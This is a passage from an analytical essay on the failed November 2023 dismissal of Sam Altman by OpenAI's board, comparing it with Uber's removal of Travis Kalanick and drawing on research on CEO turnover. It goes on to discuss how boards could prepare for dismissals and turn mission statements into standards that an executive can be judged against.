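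Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker in April 2026. They found no single decisive item in the documents compiled by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who had left to co-found Anthropic, but described them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" (quoted in Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026). Many of the incidents, such as offering two people the same job, would look minor on their own, which made the evidence hard to use in public. A director who had watched the pattern build up over years might find it convincing, but an employee who heard of one incident might wonder why anyone would be fired over it.

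*OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, also quotes Farrow and Marantz's account of a private agreement about removing Altman. When Altman became chief executive, he promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if both thought it necessary. All three confirmed the agreement existed, though Brockman called it informal and Altman disputed the account of how it came about. The board was alarmed when it later learned of the agreement, because the chief executive had in effect chosen who could remove him. By November 2023 the directors could not use it, because Brockman was on Altman's side.

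Altman denies that he meant to mislead anyone. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports his testimony that he was an honest businessman, that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". According to The New Yorker, on a call after the dismissal, directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, and he replied that he could not change his personality. He does not recall saying this. Altman has said that he was ready to accept the dismissal until others resisted it, but Farrow and Marantz describe a "government-in-exile" at his house and phone records showing more than twelve hours of calls a day.

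### The 2024 review

The investigation Altman had agreed to was the only formal attempt to settle these questions. On 8 December 2023, a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Altman rejoined the board when the investigation finished in March 2024.

According to the summary that OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal and that the directors' statement of 17 November gave their reasons accurately. It also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They had acted on a shortened timetable and did not warn important stakeholders, make a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns. They expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise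 the company. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) reports that Taylor told reporters the old board had acted in good faith.

These findings clear Altman less fully than his return to the board might suggest. A board with broad discretion can dismiss a chief executive for conduct that falls well short of *mandating* removal. The findings on procedure are also awkward for the directors, who had described their review as deliberative.

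The review is hard to assess because OpenAI published only the summary. Farrow and Marantz reported that no written report existed and that some board members thought doubts about the inquiry might make another one necessary. Altman told the reporters he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings, which a person with direct knowledge called a lie. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers but was too far removed to judge the investigation. Still, the review's finding that the process was hasty looks reliable, because Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone, independently called the process "rushed".

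### Whether safety was a reason

WilmerHale concluded that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or from concerns about the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. At the time, the directors' announcement did not give safety as a reason, and Shear denied that a disagreement about safety had led to the dismissal. News reports on 22 November suggested that staff had warned the board about a research breakthrough called Q\*, but neither WilmerHale's findings nor Sutskever's testimony supports the claim that the warning prompted the vote.

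Later accounts nevertheless contain a good deal about safety. Toner complained of inaccurate information about safety processes, and Sutskever's memo covered the GPT-4 Turbo episode. According to Farrow and Marantz in The New Yorker, Microsoft launched an early ChatGPT in India before the necessary safety review was complete. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it, and McCauley found out when an employee took her aside after a meeting. The article also quotes Sutskever's conclusion that behaviour like Altman's "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

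Distinguishing concern about a dangerous product from concern about a chief executive whose word the board could not rely on resolves much of the conflict. There is only weak evidence that the directors dismissed Altman because they thought some model was unsafe or OpenAI was moving too fast. There is better evidence that they thought they could not oversee him, and their duties included overseeing safety. WilmerHale's wording is compatible with this, though someone who read only the summary would probably conclude that safety played no part in the dismissal.

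The directors' explanation for dismissing Altman had consequences in November. They complained about his candour with the board, which employees who had joined OpenAI for its mission could easily take for a personal quarrel among six people. If the directors had told staff that Altman had misinformed the board about safety reviews, staff might have seen a connection with the mission. The directors would then have needed evidence strong enough to withstand Altman's reply.

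### What the board lacked

Nobody could legally force the directors to reinstate Altman. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, could have outvoted him. They could have accepted the resignations and kept control of what remained of the company. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think those circumstances existed in November 2023.

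Her position makes sense if closing OpenAI would have stopped dangerous work. But Microsoft was ready to hire all the staff, so the same people would probably have continued similar research at a company with no charitable mission and no nonprofit board above it. The directors would have kept their authority over an almost empty organisation, so a board that cared only about the mission could have had good reason to give in.

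Staff support mattered most, and the directors seem to have misjudged it badly. Sutskever had expected employees not "to feel strongly either way". If most of them had stayed, the board would almost certainly have won, because Microsoft would have gained only Altman and a small team, and the investors would have had no way to force the board to reinstate him.

The letter is weaker evidence of loyalty to Altman than its 745 signatures suggest, however, because each employee's best choice depended on what the others did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job at OpenAI under a new chief executive is worth 100 to an employee if all her colleagues stay, and proportionately less as they leave. With a best alternative worth 20, she should stay if she expects more than 20% of them to. If Microsoft offers her similar work with the same colleagues, and she values that at 70, she should stay only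 if she expects more than 70% to. Microsoft's offer thus made a mass departure easier to start, and once employees could see from the growing list of signatures that one was likely, even those who agreed with the board had reason to sign.

Employees had both personal and financial reasons to support Altman. Toner has said that many feared retaliation if they did not, and anyone hoping to sell shares needed the sale to go ahead. Sutskever, however, testified that he had not worried about losing his equity that weekend, although his stake was worth about $7 billion by 2026, as ABC7 News reported.

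The directors also lacked **a committed successor**. Murati seemed a strong choice because she already led research, product and safety, and had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. But she testified in 2026 that, although Altman had at times been deceptive and had undermined her, she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared that the company would fall apart. She was also exchanging messages with Altman during the crisis. Fortune (2026) describes one exchange in which she answered "Sam this is very bad" when he asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction.

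The directors had nobody ready to take her place. Two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alex Wang, reportedly turned the job down. The board also held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which they would run OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that Toner seemed the most supportive of all. Toner publicly called this false. She said she had not brought about the call and did not remember the others supporting a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute.

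The result could well have been different if the board had chosen a successor who had agreed to serve before the vote and who told staff on the first afternoon why she supported the dismissal. Employees were deciding what to expect of one another, and the first thing many of them learned about their new leader was that she wanted Altman back. The board lacked a capable successor who wanted him to stay away. Capable people should not have been hard to find, since Altman himself wrote on his return that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me".

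Control over **funding and computing** would have given the board only limited help. Microsoft could threaten to withhold OpenAI's computing, but its job offers to OpenAI's staff were decisive. A contract guaranteeing computing for several years would not have stopped anyone from leaving. A promise by Microsoft not to recruit OpenAI's staff would have addressed this more directly, but competition law restricts such agreements, and other companies could also have hired them. To match the share sale, the board would have needed a buyer willing to pay a price based on an $86 billion valuation for a company in crisis. Independent resources would have let the board hold out for longer, which might have given Shear time to begin the investigation he had promised, but they would probably not have won over the staff.

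The directors' failure to explain the dismissal more fully in public did visible damage. Murati asked for a fuller justification and did not get one that satisfied her. Employees had a single sentence about candour to weigh against the accounts of Altman and his allies. Specific examples could have given the undecided a reason to wait. But much of the directors' information was second-hand, and publishing it would have exposed Murati as a source while she was running the company. If they had published an allegation and then found that Kwon or Lightcap remembered the events differently, they might have been worse off than if they had given no explanation. To explain themselves well, the directors would first have had to do the checking they had skipped.

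The explanation and the choice of successor both depended on **preparation**. Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but thought it unfeasible until departures left a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the opportunity came, the directors rushed, which he attributed to their inexperience in board matters.

The four directors also had a reason to hurry, because they all had to vote the same way and Sutskever's vote was uncertain. He had thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for Toner to publish an article in October 2023 that he remembered as praising Anthropic. He had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and had at one point supported it. If Altman had learned of the plan, he might have persuaded one director or begun moving against another. Each interview increased the risk of a leak. If each person consulted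 had a 5% chance of revealing the plan, the chance of a leak after consulting ten people would have been 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

The directors could have reduced this conflict between secrecy and care by suspending Altman first, as the directors in the Delaware case did with their chief executive. Once an executive is on leave, a board no longer has to hide its inquiry while outside lawyers interview witnesses, and its announcement can be short because it has not yet reached a conclusion. Employees might have revolted against a suspension too, but they would have had less reason to resign at once over a decision the board could reverse. Murati might also have found it easier to fill in for a few weeks than to replace Altman permanently.

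### Poor execution or a weak structure

On one reading of these events, OpenAI's structure was sound and its directors used it badly. WilmerHale's findings on procedure and Sutskever's testimony support this. Four people with little experience of running a board removed a popular chief executive on partly unverified evidence, without a settled successor, and then told his employees almost nothing. The board of an ordinary company might well fail if it did the same. On this view, the structure did what its designers intended, since neither Microsoft nor any other investor could prevent the vote. Future directors would then need better advice and more practice rather than new powers.

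The other reading is that the structure gave the directors a right they lacked the means to exercise. Employees had a financial stake that a dispute could wipe out, the main investor also supplied the company's computing power and could hire its staff, and the directors got most of their information about the company from the people they were supposed to judge. A better-organised board would have faced the same obstacles. Some of the poor execution also followed from the structure. The directors relied on screenshots from one executive because they had no inquiry of their own, and they kept the plan secret because losing a single vote would have ended it.

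The execution reading explains more of the first two days, when Murati was still in charge and the directors could have said much more than they did. The structural reading is more convincing from Monday 20 November. By then Microsoft had made its offer and nearly all the staff had committed to leaving, and it is hard to think of anything the directors could have said to hold the company together. A more careful board would have had a much better chance, but it would still have depended on Microsoft's restraint.

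More evidence could shift this judgement, such as the order in which employees signed the letter. If most signed before they knew of Microsoft's offer, anger at the board mattered more than the security of another job, and a good explanation might have calmed them. Messages between Microsoft and the other investors on the first afternoon could show whether they wanted reasons for the dismissal or only wanted Altman back. Murati could say whether she would have served if the directors had shown her a verified case beforehand. Her testimony so far fits both readings, since she wanted a better justification and also wanted Altman to stay.

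The new board's decision to keep Altman in 2024 is an imperfect test of whether the old directors were to blame for the failed dismissal. The new board had the time, lawyers and documents that the old one had lacked, but it owed its existence to the terms of his return. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer pressed Altman on whether those terms had included the old directors' departure and the appointment of new ones vetted with Nadella's approval. Altman said he had come back at the board's invitation. A fairer test would be a well-prepared dismissal at another AI developer whose staff hold valuable shares and whose main supplier is free to hire them. If that dismissal lasted, the case for blaming OpenAI's directors would be much stronger.

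## The objection from instability and trust

OpenAI's directors gave way in November 2023 because holding out would have left them running a company with almost no staff. Critics of the power to dismiss executives conclude that a board that uses it may harm the mission more than the executive would have. They argue that dismissal may drive away the staff and money the mission depends on, possibly to a less careful rival. Directors with no stake in the company may also act on a mistake or a personal dislike. Able leaders and large investors may refuse to commit themselves to a company whose leader can be dismissed overnight. After one failed dismissal, later boards may be afraid to try again.

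### Losing staff and money

Founders seem to matter a great deal to their companies. Simple comparisons cannot show this, because boards tend to remove founders when things are already going wrong. Becker and Hvide, in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, avoided this problem by studying nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs who died, since death has less to do with how a business is doing. Their companies suffered large and lasting losses of growth and profit, and at the larger start-ups the average effect on sales was about 60%. Becker and Hvide attribute the losses to the entrepreneurs' special qualities rather than the disruption of changing leaders. If they are right, even a well-planned succession can reduce the losses only a little.

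A board, however, chooses whom to remove. Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, examined 11,929 venture-backed start-ups, about 15% of which replaced at least one founder. These companies were less likely to end in a sale or a stock-market listing, but investors may have replaced founders at companies that were already failing. To separate cause from effect, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor. Strict enforcement makes experienced executives harder to hire, so it reduces founder replacement for a reason unrelated to how the company is doing. Measured this way, replacing a founder made a good sale or listing more likely, and it seemed to help more when the founder left the company.

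In *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, Chen (2021) found that among 4,172 Danish start-ups, those that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, but the survivors among them grew considerably faster. This risk suits venture capitalists, who own stakes in many companies and expect most of them to fail. A nonprofit that controls a single AI developer has no other companies to make up for a failure.

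All three studies measure commercial success, so a founder who increased sales by breaching a mission would count as a good one. They show that removing a founder can hurt a company commercially and sometimes helps it, but they cannot show whether removal protects a public purpose.

### Uber in 2017

Uber kept operating after abruptly losing a dominant founder. Travis Kalanick and his co-founders controlled the ride-hailing company through shares with extra votes and the right to name most of the directors, according to *Governance Gone Wild* (Larcker and Tayan, 2017). In February 2017 a former employee accused Uber of ignoring sexual harassment, and the company hired two law firms. One reviewed 215 staff complaints, and Uber dismissed more than 20 people. The other conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended giving some of Kalanick's responsibilities to other executives and appointing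 more independent directors. The board unanimously adopted the second firm's recommendations. Kalanick took leave, though he kept the right to intervene in major strategic decisions.

On 20 June two venture capitalists brought Travis Kalanick a letter from five investors who held about 40% of the votes. Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) reprints it. The investors said they supported Uber's mission but that the scandals had put it at risk, and they told Kalanick to resign "immediately and permanently". They also asked for a more independent board, a search committee for the next chief executive and a qualified finance chief. Kalanick resigned the same day.

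After Kalanick resigned as chief executive, Uber had no chief operating officer, finance chief or general counsel, and 14 people who had reported to him ran the company, according to Fortune's *Uber Co-Founder Travis Kalanick Resigns as CEO Under Investor Pressure* (2017). In August the venture capital firm Benchmark, which had signed the letter, sued to remove him from the board as well. Other shareholders responded by asking Benchmark to give up its board seat, Fortune (2017) reported. Kalanick later filled two vacant board seats without warning his successor, Dara Khosrowshahi.

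Uber could still raise money. The Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to put in at least $1 billion at Uber's existing valuation of $68 billion, although it offered to buy shares from existing holders at a valuation of only $48 billion. That discount of about 29% may reflect the scandals as much as the change of leader. By April 2019 Uber was seeking a valuation of more than $80 billion in its planned share listing, according to CtW Investment Group (2019).

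Uber's five investors forced Kalanick out even though they could not outvote the other shareholders, whereas OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out. Much of the difference is that Uber's main backers wanted the founder gone and OpenAI's wanted theirs back. Uber's investors had a financial reason, because the scandals were damaging the business. In earlier years, when Uber was defying local regulators and growing fast, its board repeatedly expressed support for Kalanick. Uber also depended heavily on drivers and passengers, who were unlikely to leave out of loyalty to him, while an AI developer relies on a few hundred specialists who might. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can survive the removal of its founder, but much weaker evidence about removing an executive whose breach of the mission is making money.

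### Staff and technology passing to a rival

People who resign over an executive's dismissal usually go on doing the same work elsewhere. An ordinary board needs to worry only about the competition this creates, but a board whose mission covers all of humanity has to consider harm wherever it happens. It could therefore fail in its mission if its researchers moved to a company with weaker safety practices.

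The company would keep its trained models, code and computing contracts, and it could sue anyone who took its secrets. Waymo, Google's self-driving car division, sued Uber over an executive who had allegedly taken 14,000 confidential documents before starting a company that Uber then bought. But departing employees can legally take their knowledge and skill with them, and California generally refuses to enforce non-compete agreements. People also leave when no one has been dismissed. Uber hired 40 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics department in 2014, and several of OpenAI's early leaders left to found competitors. Only the additional departures that a dismissal causes therefore support the objection.

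The harm these departures do to the mission depends on how the rival compares with the company under the executive the board wants to remove. If he is the reason the company is careless, keeping him lets a careless project continue with all its models and computing power, whereas if he leaves and his staff follow, that project has to rebuild and the public gains some time. If he is only slightly less careful than his competitors, the board would give up a great deal for very little, and the objection succeeds.

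However, boards should be wary of treating the claim as decisive, because an executive would then be safe from dismissal whenever his staff would leave with him. He could also make himself safer by encouraging them to think of leaving together.

### Error and personal dislike

Directors without shares don't bear the financial loss that shareholders do when a good chief executive is dismissed, so they may take less care over the decision or let a grudge decide it. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, of OpenAI's new board, offered the best evidence that the previous board had made a mistake in dismissing its chief executive. They were responding to former directors Toner and McCauley, who still defended the dismissal as part of their duty to "provide independent oversight", according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

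Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist at the end of May 2024. They pointed out that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Toner and McCauley had also contributed at length to the WilmerHale review, which rejected the idea that any safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. In six months of nearly daily contact, Taylor and Summers had found Altman consistently collegial with his managers and "highly forthcoming", a phrase Business Insider quoted in *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). To Toner's complaint that the board had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, they replied that OpenAI had released it as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They agreed that AI needs effective regulation, but regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the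 review had settled.

This is a strong case. Taylor and Summers were better informed than the old directors and were free to change their view of Altman if they found he was misleading them. If they still saw no need to remove him, the old board had nearly destroyed a valuable organisation over conduct that its successors could tolerate. Their point about ChatGPT also weakens one of the best-known complaints against Altman, because few people in November 2022 expected a research preview to change the industry.

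The new directors' experience of Altman is of limited use as evidence because it began after his return. A chief executive who has just lost his job for a lack of candour has a strong reason to be candid with the next board. His behaviour in 2024 could even be a sign that the dismissal did some good. The old board's complaint was about what Altman had told its own members, and six months of good relations with other people cannot settle whether that complaint was justified.

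A chief executive who tells his directors everything he knows can still leave them badly informed. In May 2024, former employees revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements had put the shares they had already earned at risk. Altman wrote that he "did not know this was happening and I should have", according to Fortune (2024). If that is true, he could not have alerted the board to the agreements, however candid he was.

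The suggestion that the old directors acted out of personal dislike has less support. Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, argues that they showed good faith when they reinstated Altman and gave up their seats instead of letting the company dissolve. People pursuing a vendetta would probably have held on longer. But directors can act in good faith on poor evidence, and the old board had checked too little of what it had heard.

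Giving directors a financial stake would not prevent mistakes either. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan studied 1,590 changes of chief executive from 1993 to 2001 and found that boards often dismissed chief executives for bad luck. When an industry's results fell from the 75th to the 25th percentile, the probability that a board would force out its chief executive rose by about half, although no chief executive controls a whole industry. These boards answered to owners and had share prices to guide them. Directors who protect a mission may well make more mistakes, because a breach of mission is harder to measure than profit.

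### Trust in a person and trust in an institution

Critics who warn that dismissing a chief executive destroys trust may mean trust in the person or trust in the institution. The first is the belief that he will keep his word and do the job well, and the second is the belief that the institution's rules will hold whoever is in charge. Employees who work with him every day and investors who have negotiated with him can form a view of the person, but most of the public will never meet him and can rely only on the institution.

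Dismissing an executive nearly always damages trust in that person, as well as the promises and relationships that depended on them. The effect on trust in the institution depends on how the directors act. If they follow a known procedure and give reasons that hold up under questioning, people learn that the rules apply even to the most powerful person in the company. Erik Gordon, a business-school academic, told Reuters in 2017 that Uber could not credibly claim to be changing while Kalanick was "hovering in the wings", waiting to return. OpenAI's directors damaged both kinds of trust. They dismissed a leader whom most of the staff supported, and outsiders saw within days that the decision did not hold.

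A company can also lose trust by keeping an executive. Kalanick was still in charge of Uber when customers began urging one another to delete its app in 2017, and its rival Lyft gained significant market share during the campaign.

The distinction is less clear in practice, because people judge an institution by the people they know in it. An engineer who sees the chief executive every week and has never met a director will believe the executive in a dispute between the two. Directors who want staff to trust the board therefore need to make themselves known to staff long before a crisis.

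### Whether leaders and investors would commit

Dismissals are rare even in ordinary companies. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, the finance scholar Lucian Taylor (2010) modeled a board that gradually learns how able its chief executive is and dismisses him when a replacement looks worth the cost. He then calculated how high that cost would have to be to explain how rarely boards dismiss chief executives. His data covered departures from large US companies between 1970 and 2006, when about 2% of chief executives were forced out each year (The Fiscal Times, *The Cost of Entrenchment*, 2011).

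The model produces such a low dismissal rate only if boards behave as if dismissing a chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. The Fiscal Times puts the average at about $1.3 billion, of which $300 million was a real cost to the company, such as severance pay, the search for a successor and disruption. Lucian Taylor calls the rest entrenchment, meaning personal burdens on directors that shareholders do not share, such as stress or the loss of a friend. Without entrenchment, the model predicts that boards would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year and shareholder value would rise by 3%.

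Disruption is costly, but on average it explains only a small part of boards' reluctance to dismiss chief executives. Directors who know their chief executive well seem more likely to keep him too long than to dismiss him rashly. But Lucian Taylor found almost no entrenchment among the larger half of S&P 500 companies, so this may not apply to AI developers of that size.

His work also supports the worry about commitment. The 3% gain depends on nothing else changing, but shareholders may deliberately choose a friendly board to attract a talented chief executive. He expects that fewer people would want the job if boards dismissed chief executives more readily. Earlier research he cites found that when dismissed chief executives went on to run another company, the new company was 90% smaller than the old one. New chief executives might also take fewer risks. Shareholders would usually regret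 that, but people who fear reckless AI development might welcome it.

Investors have been less nervous than the objection suggests. Microsoft backed OpenAI although it had no say in whether the board dismissed Altman. When SoftBank invested in Uber, the accompanying governance changes made it harder for the founder to return, because any former officer now needed the approval of two-thirds of both the board and the shareholders to become chief executive. Investors' main objection is probably to dismissals they did not expect and cannot understand. If a board has the power to dismiss executives, investors may ask for a lower price or more notice, and able candidates may ask for more severance pay, but the mission may justify these concessions.

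### Whether one failure makes later boards timid

Altman returned with what Fortune (2023) called "a more favorable board", which has kept him as chief executive. An outsider cannot easily tell whether its members are satisfied with him or afraid to act, because in either case they would leave him alone. A new director who remembers November 2023 has good reason to think that she would lose her seat in another attempt to remove him, without changing anything.

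Boards can be timid even without such a memory. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, examined 2,977 US companies between 1993 and 2011, with 2,727 changes of chief executive. They assumed that departures from the best-performing companies had nothing to do with bad results, and used those companies as a baseline rather than trying to classify each departure as voluntary or forced. In the best-performing tenth, measured by share returns over three years, about 7.7% of chief executives left in a given year, compared with 18.7% in the worst tenth. Allowing for those who would have left anyway, the probability that bad results caused a departure in the worst tenth was (0.187 − 0.077) ÷ (1 − 0.077), or about 12% a year. Across all companies, Jenter and Lewellen attribute between 38% and 55% of departures to performance, about twice the share that earlier researchers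 had classed as forced. Founders also left after bad results.

Boards are therefore more active than the 2% figure implies. But Jenter and Lewellen also studied 412 chief executives whose companies had been involved in misconduct, such as misleading accounts. In their model, misconduct raised the annual probability of a departure caused by poor performance from 6.2% to 16.5%, but did not significantly raise the probability of a departure unrelated to performance. They conclude that boards seem willing to forgive misconduct when results are good enough.

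Boards' apparent tendency to spare successful executives is more worrying for a mission than anything that happened at OpenAI. The executive most dangerous to a mission is one whose breaches of it make money, and he is the one an ordinary board would be most inclined to forgive. The companies Jenter and Lewellen studied had no mission that outranked profit, so their data cannot show whether a nonprofit board would behave differently. The data do suggest that boards were sparing successful executives long before OpenAI's failed dismissal.

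The claim about timidity therefore gives a board good reason to avoid attempting a dismissal it is likely to lose, but little reason to give up the power to dismiss executives. A board that never dares to use that power is no better at holding executives to the mission than one that tried and failed.

### Weighing a dismissal

A simple rule brings several of these claims together. A board should dismiss an executive if

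chance of a serious breach × harm × chance that dismissal prevents it > disruption.

Harm and disruption both mean damage to the mission, measured on the same scale. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 0.3 chance the executive will commit a serious breach, which would do 100 units of damage, and a 0.5 chance that dismissing him would prevent it. Dismissal would then prevent an expected 0.3 × 100 × 0.5 = 15 units of damage. The board should keep him if the disruption would do 20 units of damage and dismiss him if it would do only 10, even though he and the evidence are the same in both cases.

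Dismissal is less likely to prevent the harm if rivals might continue the same careless work. If there is a 0.4 chance that they would, the probability that dismissal prevents the harm falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the expected gain falls to 9. Even a disruption of 10 would then outweigh the gain, so dismissal would be a mistake.

The rule can justify dismissing an executive who would probably never have committed a breach. At a disruption of 20, the board needs to think a breach more than 40% likely before it acts, but at 10 it needs only 20%. If a board dismissed executives at that lower threshold, four out of five of them would never have committed the breach. If directors put the harm at 10,000 because they fear a catastrophe, a 0.4% chance of a breach would justify dismissal even at a disruption of 20, and almost any executive could be dismissed on that basis. Directors who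 reason this way need strong evidence for their estimates, and they should count unfairness to the executive, and its effect on future candidates, as part of the disruption.

Often the best choice is to find out more first. Suppose an inquiry means a loss of 2 and would reveal for certain whether the executive is going to commit the breach. At a disruption of 20, immediate dismissal loses 5 on average. With the inquiry, the board dismisses him only in the 30% of cases where he is going to commit the breach, and each such dismissal gains 50 − 20 = 30. The average gain is 0.3 × 30 − 2 = 7. Real inquiries are less reliable, and delay can make the harm harder to prevent. If waiting cut the chance of preventing it from 0.5 to 0.3, the average gain would be only 1.

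### Lowering the disruption

A board can do a lot in advance to reduce the disruption. The table splits the example's disruption of 20 into parts, again with invented numbers, and shows how preparation might reduce the total to 10.

| Source of disruption | Unprepared | Prepared | What helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff leave | 8 | 5 | Lighter sanctions first, so that dismissal surprises nobody |
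| Investors and suppliers hold back | 5 | 2 | Funding that does not depend on one person |
| Nobody is clearly in charge | 4 | 2 | A named successor |
| People dispute the board's fairness | 3 | 1 | A procedure agreed beforehand |
| **Total** | **20** | **10** | |

*A named successor* should be someone who has already agreed to take over at short notice. If the board reviews the choice every year, talking to her won't suggest that it plans to remove the chief executive. Ewens and Marx found that investors replaced founders more often where qualified replacements were easier to hire, which fits this advice. But a chief executive may see the successor as a threat and push her out, so the board needs to watch how he treats her. It may also want a second candidate from outside the company.

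*Graduated sanctions* start with a written warning and can rise to a smaller bonus, the loss of particular responsibilities, enforced leave and finally dismissal. An executive who skimped on testing might first lose his say over when models are released. Lighter sanctions suit lesser breaches and leave a record that staff and investors can check if the board later has to impose heavier ones. Uber moved through several of these steps in 2017, from an inquiry to leave and then resignation, although its investors, not its directors, forced the resignation.

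But each step warns the executive and gives him time to organise against the board. Kalanick used his remaining rights to appoint two directors just as the board was considering a plan to reduce his influence. The board may therefore need to skip steps in the most serious cases, and the rules should allow it.

An agreed procedure would set out who investigates, how the executive can respond, how many votes the board needs and who speaks to the staff on the first day. The board and a chief executive should agree on it while negotiating his appointment, when nobody yet knows whom it will favour. He could hardly complain later that the board had ambushed him by following it. The procedure would protect him from directors with a grudge, and would also help directors answer accusations that they were acting on one. Because it would slow the board down, it needs an emergency route, such as immediate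 leave on full pay during the inquiry.

*Secured funding* means multi-year contracts for money and computing that continue when the chief executive changes. The board should resist terms that let an investor withdraw if a named person leaves, and it can schedule employees' share sales so that no single departure puts the sales at risk. A supplier with a signed contract can still recruit the company's staff, as Microsoft was ready to do in 2023, so preparation lowers the cost of staff departures in the table by less than half. If Becker and Hvide are right about how much some founders matter, part of the remaining cost comes from losing the founder's abilities, and preparation cannot remove that part.

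## Turning a mission into a standard an executive can fail

A board with a named successor and secured funding still needs to know when to dismiss an executive. It also has to persuade staff within a day or two that he has done something wrong, and few will accept that he departed from the mission if nobody can say what the mission forbids. OpenAI and Anthropic have both declared purposes so broad that an executive could defend nearly any decision under them. Some of their narrower promises are more useful to a board because it is easier to tell when an executive has broken them.

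### What would breach each mission

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It is hard to judge an executive's conduct by this mission because it describes an outcome, and nobody can be sure that the executive has failed until AGI exists. Even then, "benefits" might mean that everyone gains or only that the gains exceed the losses. OpenAI also counts the mission as fulfilled if its work helps someone else achieve it, so an executive could still claim success if another developer built AGI first.

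The Charter's principles are more specific. OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". An executive who knowingly sold a system to officers planning a coup would clearly breach this promise. If he sold a surveillance system to an elected government, directors could disagree about whether it concentrated power "unduly". OpenAI also promised to act diligently to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. An executive breaches this promise if he hides from the directors a financial interest that bears on his decisions. Toner made a complaint of this kind when she said Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Directors can investigate such a complaint without taking a view about AGI.

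OpenAI has promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be the rival having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". An executive who continued to compete after that point would breach the promise.

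The Charter does not name anyone to decide when that point has come. An executive who wants to keep competing can deny that the rival shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously or is ahead. Suppose a rival meets all three conditions and the directors are 70% likely to recognise each one, independently of the others. They would recognise all three about 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of the time. Altman's remark that many people come to trust only themselves to build AGI suggests that 70% may be too high.

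OpenAI's tax returns also contain mission statements, because a US charity has to describe its mission briefly every year. The tax authority can use the description to judge whether the charity still deserves its exemption. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's statements from 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. In 2016 OpenAI's goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make a financial return. It also wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly. OpenAI removed the aim of sharing its plans openly in 2018. In 2021 it changed the aim of helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying safe AI itself, and in 2022 it added "safely" to its aim of benefiting humanity.

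OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 still described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 return, OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence saying that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Fortune (2026) reported that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing, but Willison's texts show that OpenAI added the word only in 2022, although it had mentioned safe AI since 2016. The new sentence is almost identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI was returning to earlier wording.

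The cut still matters to a board. An executive who takes a reckless gamble that happens to pay off has benefited humanity, but not safely, and under the shortened sentence he has done nothing wrong. The phrase about financial return was also useful, because a director could have compared it with minutes showing that an executive brought a launch forward to please investors.

Anthropic's purpose has changed less. Willison (2026) found that its 2021 certificate of incorporation committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". The current wording, given in its share prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), commits it to the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. A director can judge whether a decision is "responsible" when an executive makes it. "Long-term"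 is less helpful, since the executive can defend almost any present harm as necessary for a benefit decades away.

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's prospectus and contrasts them with the company's warning that it may not achieve that purpose. Failing to achieve a purpose is different from breaching it, so the warning is less damning than it may seem. A company can fail despite being careful or succeed through luck, so a board needs a standard for executives' conduct that doesn't depend on the result.

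### The vagueness objection

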